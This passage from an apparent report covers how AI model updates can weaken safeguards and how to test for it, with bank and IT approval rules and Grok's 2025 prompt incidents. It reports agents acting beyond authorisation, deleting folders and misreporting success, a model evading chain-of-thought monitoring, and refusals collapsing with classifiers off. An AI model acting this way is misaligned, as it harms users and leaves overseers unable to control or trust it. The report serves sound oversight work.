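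Jain described a trade-off between staying within the task's limits and persisting when the work gets difficult. Training could shift this balance unintentionally. If a training exercise gives full marks for a finished task and none for stopping to ask, a model scores better by never asking. It also scores better by reporting success, unless someone checks the report. OpenAI has not said that this was the cause, and other causes are possible.

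The two faults are also worse together. If an agent deletes a folder without permission but says so, the user can restore it from a backup. If it doesn't say so, the user may find out only after the backup has expired.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how serious the faults were. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision to halt the rollout but called for independent oversight, and noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined what it meant by scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the available information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

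OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the company's safety report. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It was also easier to talk out of its refusals, which OpenAI partly corrected by changing the set of high-risk requests the model refuses. Seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra over honesty about its actions, OpenAI had released a model that did worse than GPT-6 Astra on a related measure. The new fault may well be smaller than the one that led to the cancellation, but without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, outsiders can't tell how OpenAI decided what was acceptable to release.

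### What caught each loss

A third case came to light between the cancellation and the release. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, including a variant with the external biological classifiers switched off. That variant refused only 2.1 percent of the dangerous requests on one benchmark, while earlier OpenAI models in the same setup had refused all of them, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated variants on November 6. The updated model refused every request with the classifiers off.

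In every version with the full set of safeguards, the classifiers blocked every request. A test of the finished product would therefore have given the same perfect score before and after the model itself stopped refusing. The change still mattered, because classifiers can fail and a developer may turn them off for trusted customers. However, the variant was an early one, and OpenAI might have found the problem without help.

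| | GPT-4o update | GPT-6.1 Astra | Early GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| What became worse | Candour with users | Honesty about actions, asking permission | The model's own refusals on one benchmark |
| What made OpenAI act | Usage and feedback after release | Its own tests | An outside tester's report |
| Public exposure | Four to five days | No release | None in the released version |

The main difference between the first two cases is that by 2026 OpenAI had tests for the behaviours that got worse and was willing to cancel a release because of the results. It needed both. In April 2025 it already had some tests for deception, but they mostly did not block releases, so a model with a fault like GPT-6.1 Astra's could have been released even if the tests had detected it. The cancellation is consistent with the promises OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update, but it doesn't prove that the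 new rules caused the decision. OpenAI also had a much stronger reason for caution in 2026, because a model that acts on a user's accounts can do more damage than one that flatters.

The GPT-4o case also shows the value of human testers, who sensed a problem that no test measured. But their unease was vague and had to be weighed against encouraging test results. A rule that any tester's doubt can stop a release would have caught this update, but it would also delay many good ones. To judge such a rule, one would need to know how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, which OpenAI doesn't report.

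Passing a test after a repair is weaker evidence than passing it the first time. Barez pointed out that training a model to do better on the test where a problem appeared may not remove the cause, and asked for evidence that the improvement holds elsewhere. Likewise, the return to 100 percent in SecureBio's result shows that the model refuses those requests again, but other dangerous requests need their own tests.

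### Updates that strengthened safeguards

An update can also make a model safer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was much harder to trick into unsafe answers than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also gave safer answers to difficult requests and refused fewer harmless ones, which shows that a developer can reduce needless refusals without giving up the necessary ones. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

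The clearest improvement was in staying within the limits of a task. After an incident involving its agents and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so in 48 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI achieved these gains deliberately, partly by changing the training data and how it graded answers. The gains could be fragile, since GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on authorisation within the same month.

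The same update also weakened another protection. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. If the flags came from monitors that read this reasoning, they could have halved partly because the monitors missed more. The result for staying within limits is better evidence because it concerns what the model did.

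A release can strengthen safeguards in one model and weaken them in a related one, and a single safety score for the release would hide the difference. OpenAI tested the GPT-5.2 models with attempts to trick them into unsafe answers. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, did better than its predecessor, but the faster GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than its predecessor. Part of Instant's decline came from grading errors, and part was a real regression on requests about illegal activity.

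### How far this applies to a regime shift

None of these updates was a response to a sudden change in the world. OpenAI wanted more helpful and capable products, presumably under pressure from competitors. The cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often emergency updates damage safeguards. But the damage occurs the same way whatever the developer's reason for training. If training on harmless maths problems can weaken refusals, training on harmless texts about a new disease can too.

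Suppose a pandemic begins and a chatbot's medical advice is suddenly out of date. The provider can add the new guidance to the documents the model searches, which doesn't change the model's weights or learned refusals. It can also put the guidance in the system prompt, but editing the prompt can also undo safeguards, as happened with xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025. If the provider fine-tunes the model, it will naturally first test whether the advice is now correct. The model could pass that test even though fine-tuning has made it more willing to explain how to make a dangerous drug at home. User feedback could also be less reliable than usual, because frightened people may prefer a reassuring answer to an accurate one.

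Reversing an update or cancelling a release would also be harder during a regime shift. In April 2025, OpenAI could return to a version that still worked as well as it had the week before. When it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, customers kept a model that was less than a month old. In a regime shift, the existing version may be giving dangerous advice, so a provider has a stronger reason to release a replacement that has failed a safety test.

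A model's safeguards can also become inadequate without an update. Afdideh and colleagues describe "alignment drift", in which a model's behaviour stays the same while standards of safety change. In February 2020, a chatbot that encouraged a lonely user to visit elderly relatives would have been giving kind and harmless advice. By April the same advice could have put those relatives in hospital, but a test written before the pandemic would still have marked it as safe.

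## Comparing versions to find out what changed

To find out what an update changed, a developer has to know what went into the old and new versions and run both on the same cases. This is easy to arrange before the update but may be impossible afterwards if the team has overwritten the old training data or a supplier has withdrawn the old model.

### What to record

A good record lets someone who was not involved rebuild both versions. For the loan model, an entry might look like this:

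| Record | Example | What a later reader can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Data window | A stored copy of loans granted from October 2019 to March 2020 | Whether some type of borrower was missing |
| Labels | "Default" means 90 days late, and paused loans count as current | Whether the meaning of the outcome changed |
| Objective | Predict default, with every loan counting equally | Whether the bank now fits for something else |
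| Code | Versions of the training and data-preparation programs | Whether the same data still produce the same model |
| Thresholds | Decline above 5 percent, human review from 3 to 5 | Who moved across a cut-off |
| Prompts | None here, but the full text for a chatbot | Which instructions changed |
| Test results | Both versions' output on every test case | Which cases changed |
| Approver | Name, time, reason and any checks skipped | Who accepted which risk |

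Teams often keep only average test results, and two averages can't show which applicants were affected.

Records for AI agents need a few more entries. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes that banks record each agent's model version, its tools, the other agents it depends on, and a hash of its system prompt. When an agent passes its tests, the bank would log the time and the version of the test suite. At every call, software would compare the prompt's hash with the recorded one and suspend the agent if they differ.

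Such a check might have caught the altered system prompts that reached Grok users on X three times in 2025. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI blamed two incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. The check would not stop an employee who can also edit the register. A hash shows only that a prompt changed, so the bank also has to keep the prompt's text.

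### Gains that hide losses

Suppose a model is right on 90 percent of 10,000 cases and its replacement is right on 91 percent. Running both on the same cases might give these counts:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,700 | 300 |
| Old version wrong | 400 | 600 |

A *negative flip* is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Here there are 300 negative flips, but accuracy still rises because there are 400 gains. The two accuracy figures alone are consistent with any number of negative flips from 0 to 900.

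McNemar's test checks whether the gains outnumber the losses by more than chance would explain:

z = (gains − losses) / √(gains + losses) = 100 / √700 ≈ 3.8

The formula uses only the 700 cases on which the versions differ. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains that the other cases contain no information about a difference between versions. If the versions were equally good, a z this far from zero would occur less than once in 5,000 comparisons. A test that ignored the pairing would give a z of only 2.4.

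The improvement is therefore almost certainly real, but there are still 300 new failures to inspect, and the harm they do may outweigh the gains. A reviewer with little time can start with a random sample of 50. If one cause accounts for a tenth of the 300 failures, the chance that the sample misses it is below 1 percent.

Both versions have to run on the same cases because conditions may still be changing. Sadeghian and colleagues point out that even a canary release compares versions on shifting data. If a bank compared the old model's March results with the new model's April results, it would mix up the effect of the update with the effect of any change in conditions between the two months.

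An update can cause negative flips even when it improves results overall. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced a keyword retriever, the component that finds passages for a language model to read, with a neural one and tested both on 3,452 questions. The number of questions with a relevant passage in the top ten results rose from 1,600 to 2,959. The new retriever fixed 1,422 questions but broke 63 that had worked before. Merging the two retrievers' rankings cut the broken questions to 12, but it also reduced the net gain from 1,359 to 997.

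The number of flips depends on what counts as success. On another set, whose questions often need several passages, the same replacement lost 2.4 percent of the old successes if one relevant passage was enough, and 12.3 percent if the retriever had to find all the relevant passages.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of small open language models. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, accuracy on 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions rose by 2.1 points, but the new model failed 365 (29 percent) of the 1,245 questions the old model had answered correctly. On school maths problems, it failed only 31 of the 1,196 the old model had solved.

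They also looked for a warning sign of likely flips in deployment, such as low confidence in the new answer. No sign worked best for every task and update. In three trials, they sent the riskiest tenth of questions back to the old model, but this clearly raised accuracy in only one. This fallback is even less attractive after a regime shift, because the old model may be the one that failed.

Developers can also train a new model to keep the old model's correct answers, as *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) does for image classifiers that learn new categories. But a sudden change in conditions can make some of those answers wrong. Developers then have to check the labels before comparing versions, or they will count correct changes as negative flips.

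### Separating changes from noise

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so some answers flip without any update. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), researchers asked Claude Opus 5 to judge the same 18 flawed items twice. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but seven of its verdicts changed. This was the least stable of the sets they repeated. On most of the others, at least 19 of 20 verdicts stayed the same.

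A developer can measure this noise by running the old version twice and comparing the results. If the comparison shows 250 flips in each direction, most of the 300 negative flips in the example may be noise. If it shows five in each direction, the update caused nearly all of the 300.

Asking each question several times gives a more detailed comparison. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 the same 2,000 questions ten times each. Qwen3's accuracy was 2.8 points higher overall, but while 15.3 percent of questions became reliably easier, 12.7 percent became reliably harder. Qwen3 did better in economics, physics and psychology but worse in law, so a law firm that upgraded because of the higher average could have ended up with a worse tool.

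When Cacioli randomly swapped the version labels, the number of questions that seemed to get harder sometimes exceeded the real count, so the overall count of losses is weaker evidence than the count of gains. But many individual changes were too large to be noise. Among the questions that reliably changed in either direction, the median change was nine answers out of ten. Developers may need fewer than ten repetitions, since Cacioli estimates that three already give fairly reliable results.

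### How many trials a safeguard test needs

General accuracy tests contain few dangerous requests, so they reveal little about safeguards. Tests of a safeguard need many trials because its failures should be rare. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

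highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / n

A model that passes 300 trials without a failure could still fail about 1 percent of the time. If users made 100,000 similar requests a day, that would be 1,000 daily failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a failure rate of 0.1 percent takes about 2,995 trials without a failure. A perfect score on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, rules out only rates above 0.57 percent.

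These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty rewordings of each of ten requests are much weaker evidence than 300 different requests. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that an authority set the acceptable failure rate before testing begins. That rate also determines how many trials are needed. Without a rate set in advance, a team that sees no failures in 300 trials will be tempted to decide that 1 percent is acceptable.

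Telling whether an update made a safeguard worse takes more trials than ruling out a high failure rate. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in either direction, the number of trials per version is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For 1 and 2 percent, this gives about 2,300.

The formula applies when each version receives a separate set of requests. When both receive the same requests, the number needed depends on how often their results differ. *The Cost of Language* (2026) makes this point about paired tests in general. If the new version fails on every request the old one failed on, plus an equal number of others, about 800 requests are enough. If the two versions fail on entirely different requests, pairing doesn't reduce the number needed.

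### An update due tomorrow

Suppose a provider has to replace a chatbot tomorrow because its medical advice has become dangerous. Testing both versions on 2,300 requests produces 4,600 answers. Grading them at two minutes each would take one person 153 hours, or 19 working days. The table uses the formula above to give the smallest rise from a 1 percent failure rate that a smaller test would usually detect.

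| Trials per version | Failure rate the test would usually detect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 300 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 2.7% |
| 2,300 | 2% |

Three people can grade 300 answers from each version in a day. That is enough to notice a collapse in refusals like the one in the early GPT-6.2 Astra variant, but not enough to notice that failures have doubled.

Another model can grade the answers much faster, but its mistakes add noise. If it catches every real failure but also flags 1 percent of safe answers, the number of trials needed to tell a 1 percent failure rate from a 2 percent rate rises from 2,300 to about 3,900. The provider can save more time by testing the old version before any emergency, though it will still need to test both versions on new kinds of request.

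Better attacks can also reduce the number of trials needed. Kaur gives an example with invented numbers, in which an attack succeeds 90 percent of the time on an unsafe model and 10 percent on a safe one. One failed attempt is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts that rarely cause harm. An attack that succeeds almost as often on safe models is much less informative, so the provider should first check that its attacks distinguish known good versions from bad ones.

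A provider that releases an update before testing is finished should record what the test ruled out, such as "no failures in 300 trials, so the failure rate is probably below 1 percent", rather than just "passed". It can then run the remaining trials while the new version is in use. Adding documents instead of fine-tuning the model would leave less to retest.

### Groups, rare cases and old test suites

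Accuracy can rise overall but fall for one group. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 applicants in the earlier example work in restaurants, and for this group the new model corrects 10 of the old model's errors but makes 40 new ones. Accuracy for the group falls by 6 points (z = −4.2), although accuracy for all applicants rises by one point.

Checking many groups produces false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a 5 percent false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. A simple correction is to require a z beyond about 3 instead of 2. The restaurant workers' result still meets this threshold. The same problem arises when a team compares several candidate versions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) gives a method that handles any number of models and also accounts for related questions.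 Related cases matter in hospitals too, because five flips from one patient's five stays are weaker evidence than five flips from five patients.

Groups with only a handful of cases need a *regression suite* instead, which is a fixed set of cases that every new version must handle correctly. A payment company, for example, could use its file of old frauds. Software teams use such suites to make sure old bugs don't return.

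A sudden change in conditions makes a test suite out of date. Some of its reference answers become wrong, such as advice to visit elderly relatives in April 2020. It also lacks the new kinds of cases, and its mix of cases no longer matches current use. OpenAI raises this last risk for WildChat, a collection of conversations that users volunteered. People now use AI differently, so older public chats may not produce the same failures as current private ones.

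Deleting outdated test cases is risky, because a hurried team may delete the ones its new model fails. It is safer to keep each case with a date and the conditions under which its answer holds, and to have someone outside the team approve any change. When the suite changes, the team has to run the old version on the new suite too. Otherwise a higher score may only mean the questions got easier.

### Finding differences nobody expected

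Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that human-written tests cover only risks that someone has thought of. For example, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025. Several newer methods look for differences between versions without a list of what to check.

One way to compare versions is to replay real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the candidate model write the next answer. Reviewers can then look for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how common they will be. In tests with GPT-5 models, the simulation correctly predicted 92 percent of the time whether errors would become more or less frequent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. OpenAI's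 *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to targeted tests.

Replay works less well just after a regime shift, when the stored conversations contain few or none of the new questions. A provider could replay the most recent day's conversations instead, but those may not include rare failures. Replaying a single answer also can't show how a user would have reacted to it, so it can miss much of the harm from flattery, which happens over a long conversation.

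A second method is to give both versions' answers to another language model and ask it to describe how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that an improved version of this method did about as well as one based on internal features. It also tended to find broader differences, such as a change of tone across many topics. The method needs only the answers, so customers can use it too. A reviewer still has to confirm each description on new prompts, since a language model can describe a pattern that isn't there.

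### Comparing the insides of two models

Developers with access to the weights can also compare the internal activity of two versions of a model. This activity is a long list of numbers produced as the model processes text. A *crosscoder* learns a set of features from which it can rebuild the activity of both versions. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. A feature that helps rebuild only one version's activity points to a possible difference between them.

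In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used crosscoders to compare models with different architectures. Earlier work had mostly compared a model with its own fine-tuned version. Ordinary crosscoders tend to find features the models share, so Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the crosscoder's dictionary for each model. When they compared Meta's Llama 3.1 with Alibaba's Qwen3, they found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and one for agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions in Qwen. Turning the Qwen feature up or down changed how much the model censored its answers on topics sensitive in China, which is good evidence that the feature affects behaviour.

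Nobody knows how much such a comparison misses in real models, because no full list of their differences exists. On artificial data with 102 known differences, the new design found more of them than ordinary crosscoders did but usually also raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because a missed difference is worse than a false alarm in a safety audit. In an emergency, however, false alarms use up reviewers' time. Jiralerspong and Bricken also suggest that such a comparison could have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release, but they did not test this.

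Simpler methods sometimes work better. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, describe artefacts in crosscoders. They found many more features specific to the chat model when they instead built a dictionary directly from the difference between the two models' activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow topic changes a model's activity even on the first few words of random text, and that these changes reveal the topic. This could help a team that has lost the record of an emergency fine-tune. A broad update that mixes many kinds of data may leave traces that are much harder to read.

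An older method, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for research on how neural networks work internally, separates the effect of new training data from the effect of changes in the model. Using it requires both versions of the model and the data they were trained on, which is another reason to keep all three.

### Detecting a supplier's changes

A customer who uses a model through a supplier's programming interface, or API, usually can't see its weights and may not know that it has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats detecting a change as a statistical test of whether the model is the same as before. Possible changes include further training, a new system prompt, replacement by a smaller imitation, and *quantisation*, which stores the weights less precisely to save money.

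The test by Chauvin and colleagues takes very little computing. Before a model writes a token (a word or part of one), it computes a probability for every possible token, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. The test works as follows:

1. Send the single letter "x" several times and record the log probabilities for the first token of each answer.
2. Do the same later.
3. Average each token's values within each period, and compute S, the mean absolute difference between the two periods.
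4. Shuffle the answers between the periods many times and recompute S. If few shuffles give an S as large as the real one, the model or the system around it has probably changed.

The repetition is necessary because these values vary slightly even when nothing has changed. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It was worse at detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which changes the weights much less. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

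Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 model endpoints (each a model as served by one provider) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to be stable. No provider confirmed a change. Two of those the researchers asked declined to give details, and two did not reply. The researchers set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so they probably missed small changes. The test also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware.

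Only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on a large marketplace returned log probabilities. For the rest, customers can compare the generated text. *You've Changed* (2025) applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to large samples of text from two dates. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) checks whether a provider serves the open-weight model it advertises. It warns that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test queries and send only those to the genuine model.

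None of these tests shows whether a change did harm, so a customer who gets an alarm should rerun the regression suite and the safeguard tests.

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a stricter response for banks. When a supplier releases a new version of the model behind an agent, the bank immediately suspends the agent and discards the baseline it used to monitor the agent's reasoning. The agent returns to service only after it passes validation again, and the bank may not waive this requirement for agents in the two highest risk tiers. For the top tier, the new baseline needs at least 500 recorded runs, and people must review at least a tenth of them.

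The rule prevents a bank from relying on tests of a model it no longer uses, but it could often put agents out of service. Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. A bank with 20 endpoints would have about 17 suspensions a year if it treated each one as a new version. If revalidation took a week, at least one agent would be out of service for about a third of the year. A supplier might also update its model during a crisis, when the bank most needs the agent.

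The proposal relies on the supplier's API to report a new version, so it would miss silent changes unless the bank added a statistical test. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested other parts of their system in a simulation with 17 agents and artificial data, but not this rule. A bank could avoid many suspensions by paying for a fixed version and switching to the next only after validating it, provided that the supplier keeps the old version available and unchanged.

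### Which evidence each update invalidates

The table is for cases where the operator changed one thing at a time. If the operator makes several changes together, they have to repeat the checks for each one and also test the combination.

| Change | Earlier evidence it invalidates | What to run first |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Alert, approval and error rates, overall and by group | Both thresholds on the same current cases |
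| Overlay | Accuracy and group results for the final scores | Scores with and without the overlay, by group |
| Recalibration | Results that depend on a cut-off, and tests of software that uses the scores | A list of cases that cross a cut-off |
| Retraining | Accuracy, calibration, group and rare-case results | A paired comparison and the stored rare cases |
| New input or objective | All of the above, and the case for the model's stated use | Cases where the new input is missing, or where the two objectives disagree |
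| Document store or retriever | Accuracy of answers that use the documents | Questions the old version answered correctly |
| System prompt | Behaviour and safety results for the product | Safeguard tests and ordinary tasks with the new prompt |
| Fine-tuning | All behaviour and safety results, even on unrelated topics | Safeguard tests with the outside classifiers on and off |
| Outside classifier | Safety and needless-refusal results for the whole product, but not for the model alone | Dangerous and harmless requests to the whole product |
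| Hardware or quantisation | Results on close calls, and exact repeatability | Repeated runs of the regression suite |
| Supplier's new model | Everything measured on the old model | The full suite, before switching if possible |
| No update, but a regime shift | Accuracy, calibration and any test whose right answer has changed | The current version on newly labelled cases |

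## Who approves an emergency update

When a model has to be replaced by the next day, someone must decide whether to release the update before testing is finished. A bank normally divides this decision among several people with different interests. In an emergency, it can fall to whoever is on duty, who may be the developer who wrote the update.

### How banks normally divide the decision

US banks took their division of roles from the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). For a loan model, the lending department owns the model and is responsible for its performance. Validators test it and should have no stake in whether it passes. Risk-control staff, or a committee, can restrict its use. Internal auditors check afterwards that everyone carried out their role.

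According to the guidance, the separation matters because people rarely challenge a result that benefits them. In a downturn, a lending division that wants to lend less anyway has little reason to question a model that rejects too many good applicants.

| Role | Normal task | What an emergency removes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the update and documents its limits | Labelled cases from the new conditions, and time to write anything down |
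| Validator | Tests the update independently | Time, and often independence, if only the developers can diagnose the fault quickly |
| Business owner | Confirms that the model suits its use | Patience, because losses grow every day |
| Approver | Weighs the validator's findings | The findings |

A bank can protect some independence by keeping a validator on call. In two hours, the validator could review a list of applicants whose decisions would change and ask why, though that is not enough time to validate a new loan model.

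### What US guidance has allowed since April 2026

SR 26-2, the 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators, replaced the 2011 text. It keeps validation before first use as the general practice but allows for cases where "an urgent business need" requires a bank to use a model sooner. The bank should then pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. Our bank might use a hurried refit only for loans below $10,000, track missed first payments every week, and warn loan officers that nobody has tested the model on self-employed applicants.

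The regulators do not define "urgent business need," name anyone who can declare one, or set a deadline for finishing the validation. The term also covers more than emergencies, since a bank could claim an urgent business need to match a competitor's new product before the holidays.

The 2011 guidance was stricter on these points. It let risk-control staff grant temporary exceptions to the usual validation, with other controls in place, such as a timeline for completing the validation and limits on the model's use. It also called for validating material changes before they went live and for independently reviewing even a recalibration. SR 26-2 mentions use before validation is complete only in connection with a model's first use. For later changes, it makes the timing of validation depend on how often and how much the model changes, among other things.

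SR 26-2 is also explicitly unenforceable, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for ignoring it. Regulators can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model management. The 2011 text was guidance too, but examiners long treated it as if it had the force of law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The 2011 timelines therefore probably mattered more than their legal status suggests.

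The change has a reasonable defence. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), from another law firm, reports complaints that examiners had applied the old guidance more rigidly than regulators intended, especially at small banks. The new guidance is expected to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, where the previous threshold was $1 billion. Orrick also notes that regulators now emphasise validators' independence less and the rigour of the review more. In an emergency, that could help a small bank whose only expert on a model is the person who built it, but it also makes it easier for a large bank to let developers check their own work.

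A loan model needs more than one validation deadline because it takes a year to learn which borrowers default. The 2011 guidance handled this delay by pairing long-run tests with early-warning measures that start soon after release. A bank could similarly allow two weeks for checking the code and comparing old and new decisions on the same applicants, and a year for comparing the model's predictions with actual defaults.

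### The missing consultation on AI

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. Banks are supposed to apply their general risk controls to these systems. An article in American Banker objected that this leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, by themselves.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the regulators would issue a public request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In July, CRA's consultancy report *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. There was no sign of it by early December.

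By June, examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. On November 4, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the US government's new term for AI in general, not just for systems that surpass people.

The OCC (2026) aims the framework mainly at the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more harm, however simple the technology. A basic program that can start payments may need more oversight than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. Under the framework, a bank may reassess a system after a material change, consider how reversible the system's actions are, give someone authority to approve it at important stages, and test how to suspend it (Morrison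 Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

The word "may" matters because the framework creates no enforceable standards either. A US bank that wants to rewrite its chatbot's system prompt overnight can find useful questions in the framework, but no binding rule on who must approve the change.

Many banks may also be unable to stop such a system quickly. Crosman (2026), in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, describes a Wolters Kluwer study that found most banks unprepared to stop or report a failing AI model. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance products to banks, so it has an interest in the result. Still, a rule that lets someone pause a model only works if the bank has built a way to pause it.

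### British banks and IT departments

The Bank of England's SS1/23, a set of model-risk principles in effect since May 2024, is closer to the old American approach. It applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital, and it does not exclude generative AI. A bank can make an exception for a model that validators have not finished testing or that keeps missing its performance limits. The exception should be temporary, include an adjustment to the model's output, and have senior management's support. The principles also require a named senior manager to take overall responsibility for how the bank manages model risk.

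IT departments have handled emergency changes for much longer than teams that run AI models. Many follow ITIL, widely used guidance on running IT services, which sorts changes into three types. Staff can make a *standard* change, such as a routine password reset, without asking because the procedure is already approved. A *normal* change must be assessed and approved first. An *emergency* change goes to a small group, often called an emergency change advisory board, that can meet at short notice. Staff should still do as much of the usual testing as time allows, but they can complete some of the documentation afterwards.

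| | Who can allow early use | Conditions | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2011 | Risk-control staff | Other controls, such as limits on use | Temporary, with a timeline for validation |
| US guidance, 2026 | Not specified | Attention to limitations, disclosure, suitable controls | None |
| SS1/23 | Senior management supports the exception | Adjustment to the output | Temporary, but no fixed period |
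| ITIL | Small emergency board | As much normal testing as possible | Remaining paperwork follows the change |

An emergency board suits failures that appear quickly, such as a website that stops loading, because its members can see within minutes whether the fix worked. They would learn much less from watching a new credit model for an afternoon, and a board of only engineers may not think to ask which borrowers the model rejects. A model's emergency board therefore needs a member who knows the people affected, such as a nurse or a loan officer, and a set date to meet again and review the results.

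There is also evidence that approval boards can slow changes without making them safer. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim surveyed IT workers. Organisations that required approval from outside the team released software more slowly and took longer to restore service after a failure, but their changes did not fail less often. This is a correlation, and the reason may be that organisations with fragile systems are more likely to introduce boards. The survey also measured only failures that someone noticed, and the worst errors in a lending or medical model may never show up as a failed release.

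### Two changes to Grok that escaped review

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users' questions publicly on the social network X. In 2025 it twice misbehaved badly after a change to its instructions, and xAI published a short account each time. These cases show two ways a live change can get past review, although neither change was an emergency update.

In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 and changed the system prompt to make Grok give a particular answer on a political topic. The company's rules therefore required review, but no technical control enforced it. xAI promised to add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, to publish its prompts, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's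 answers around the clock.

In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. According to xAI, an update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 to code that feeds into the bot had brought old instructions back into use. These included instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. When users posted extremist views, Grok echoed them. xAI stressed that the underlying language model had not changed.

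xAI did not say whether anyone had reviewed the July update. A reviewer could have read the new code and found nothing wrong with it, because the harmful text was already in the system. A rule that covers edits to the prompt might not have applied at all. Reviewers would have had a better chance if the system had shown them the complete instructions Grok would receive before and after the update, whichever file an engineer had edited.

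xAI was also slow to respond. It noticed the bad answers on the morning of July 8 and began to test which instructions were causing them. It switched off Grok's replies on X at about 3:13 p.m., roughly 16 hours after the update. In its account, xAI does not explain who could have switched them off earlier. xAI needed the investigation to repair Grok, but it could have decided to pause the replies without waiting for the results.

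These are the company's own explanations, and outsiders cannot confirm who made the May change or why. Even so, a technical lock could have stopped the May change, while the July change needed a test of the whole product and someone with authority to turn it off.

### Does review cost more than it saves?

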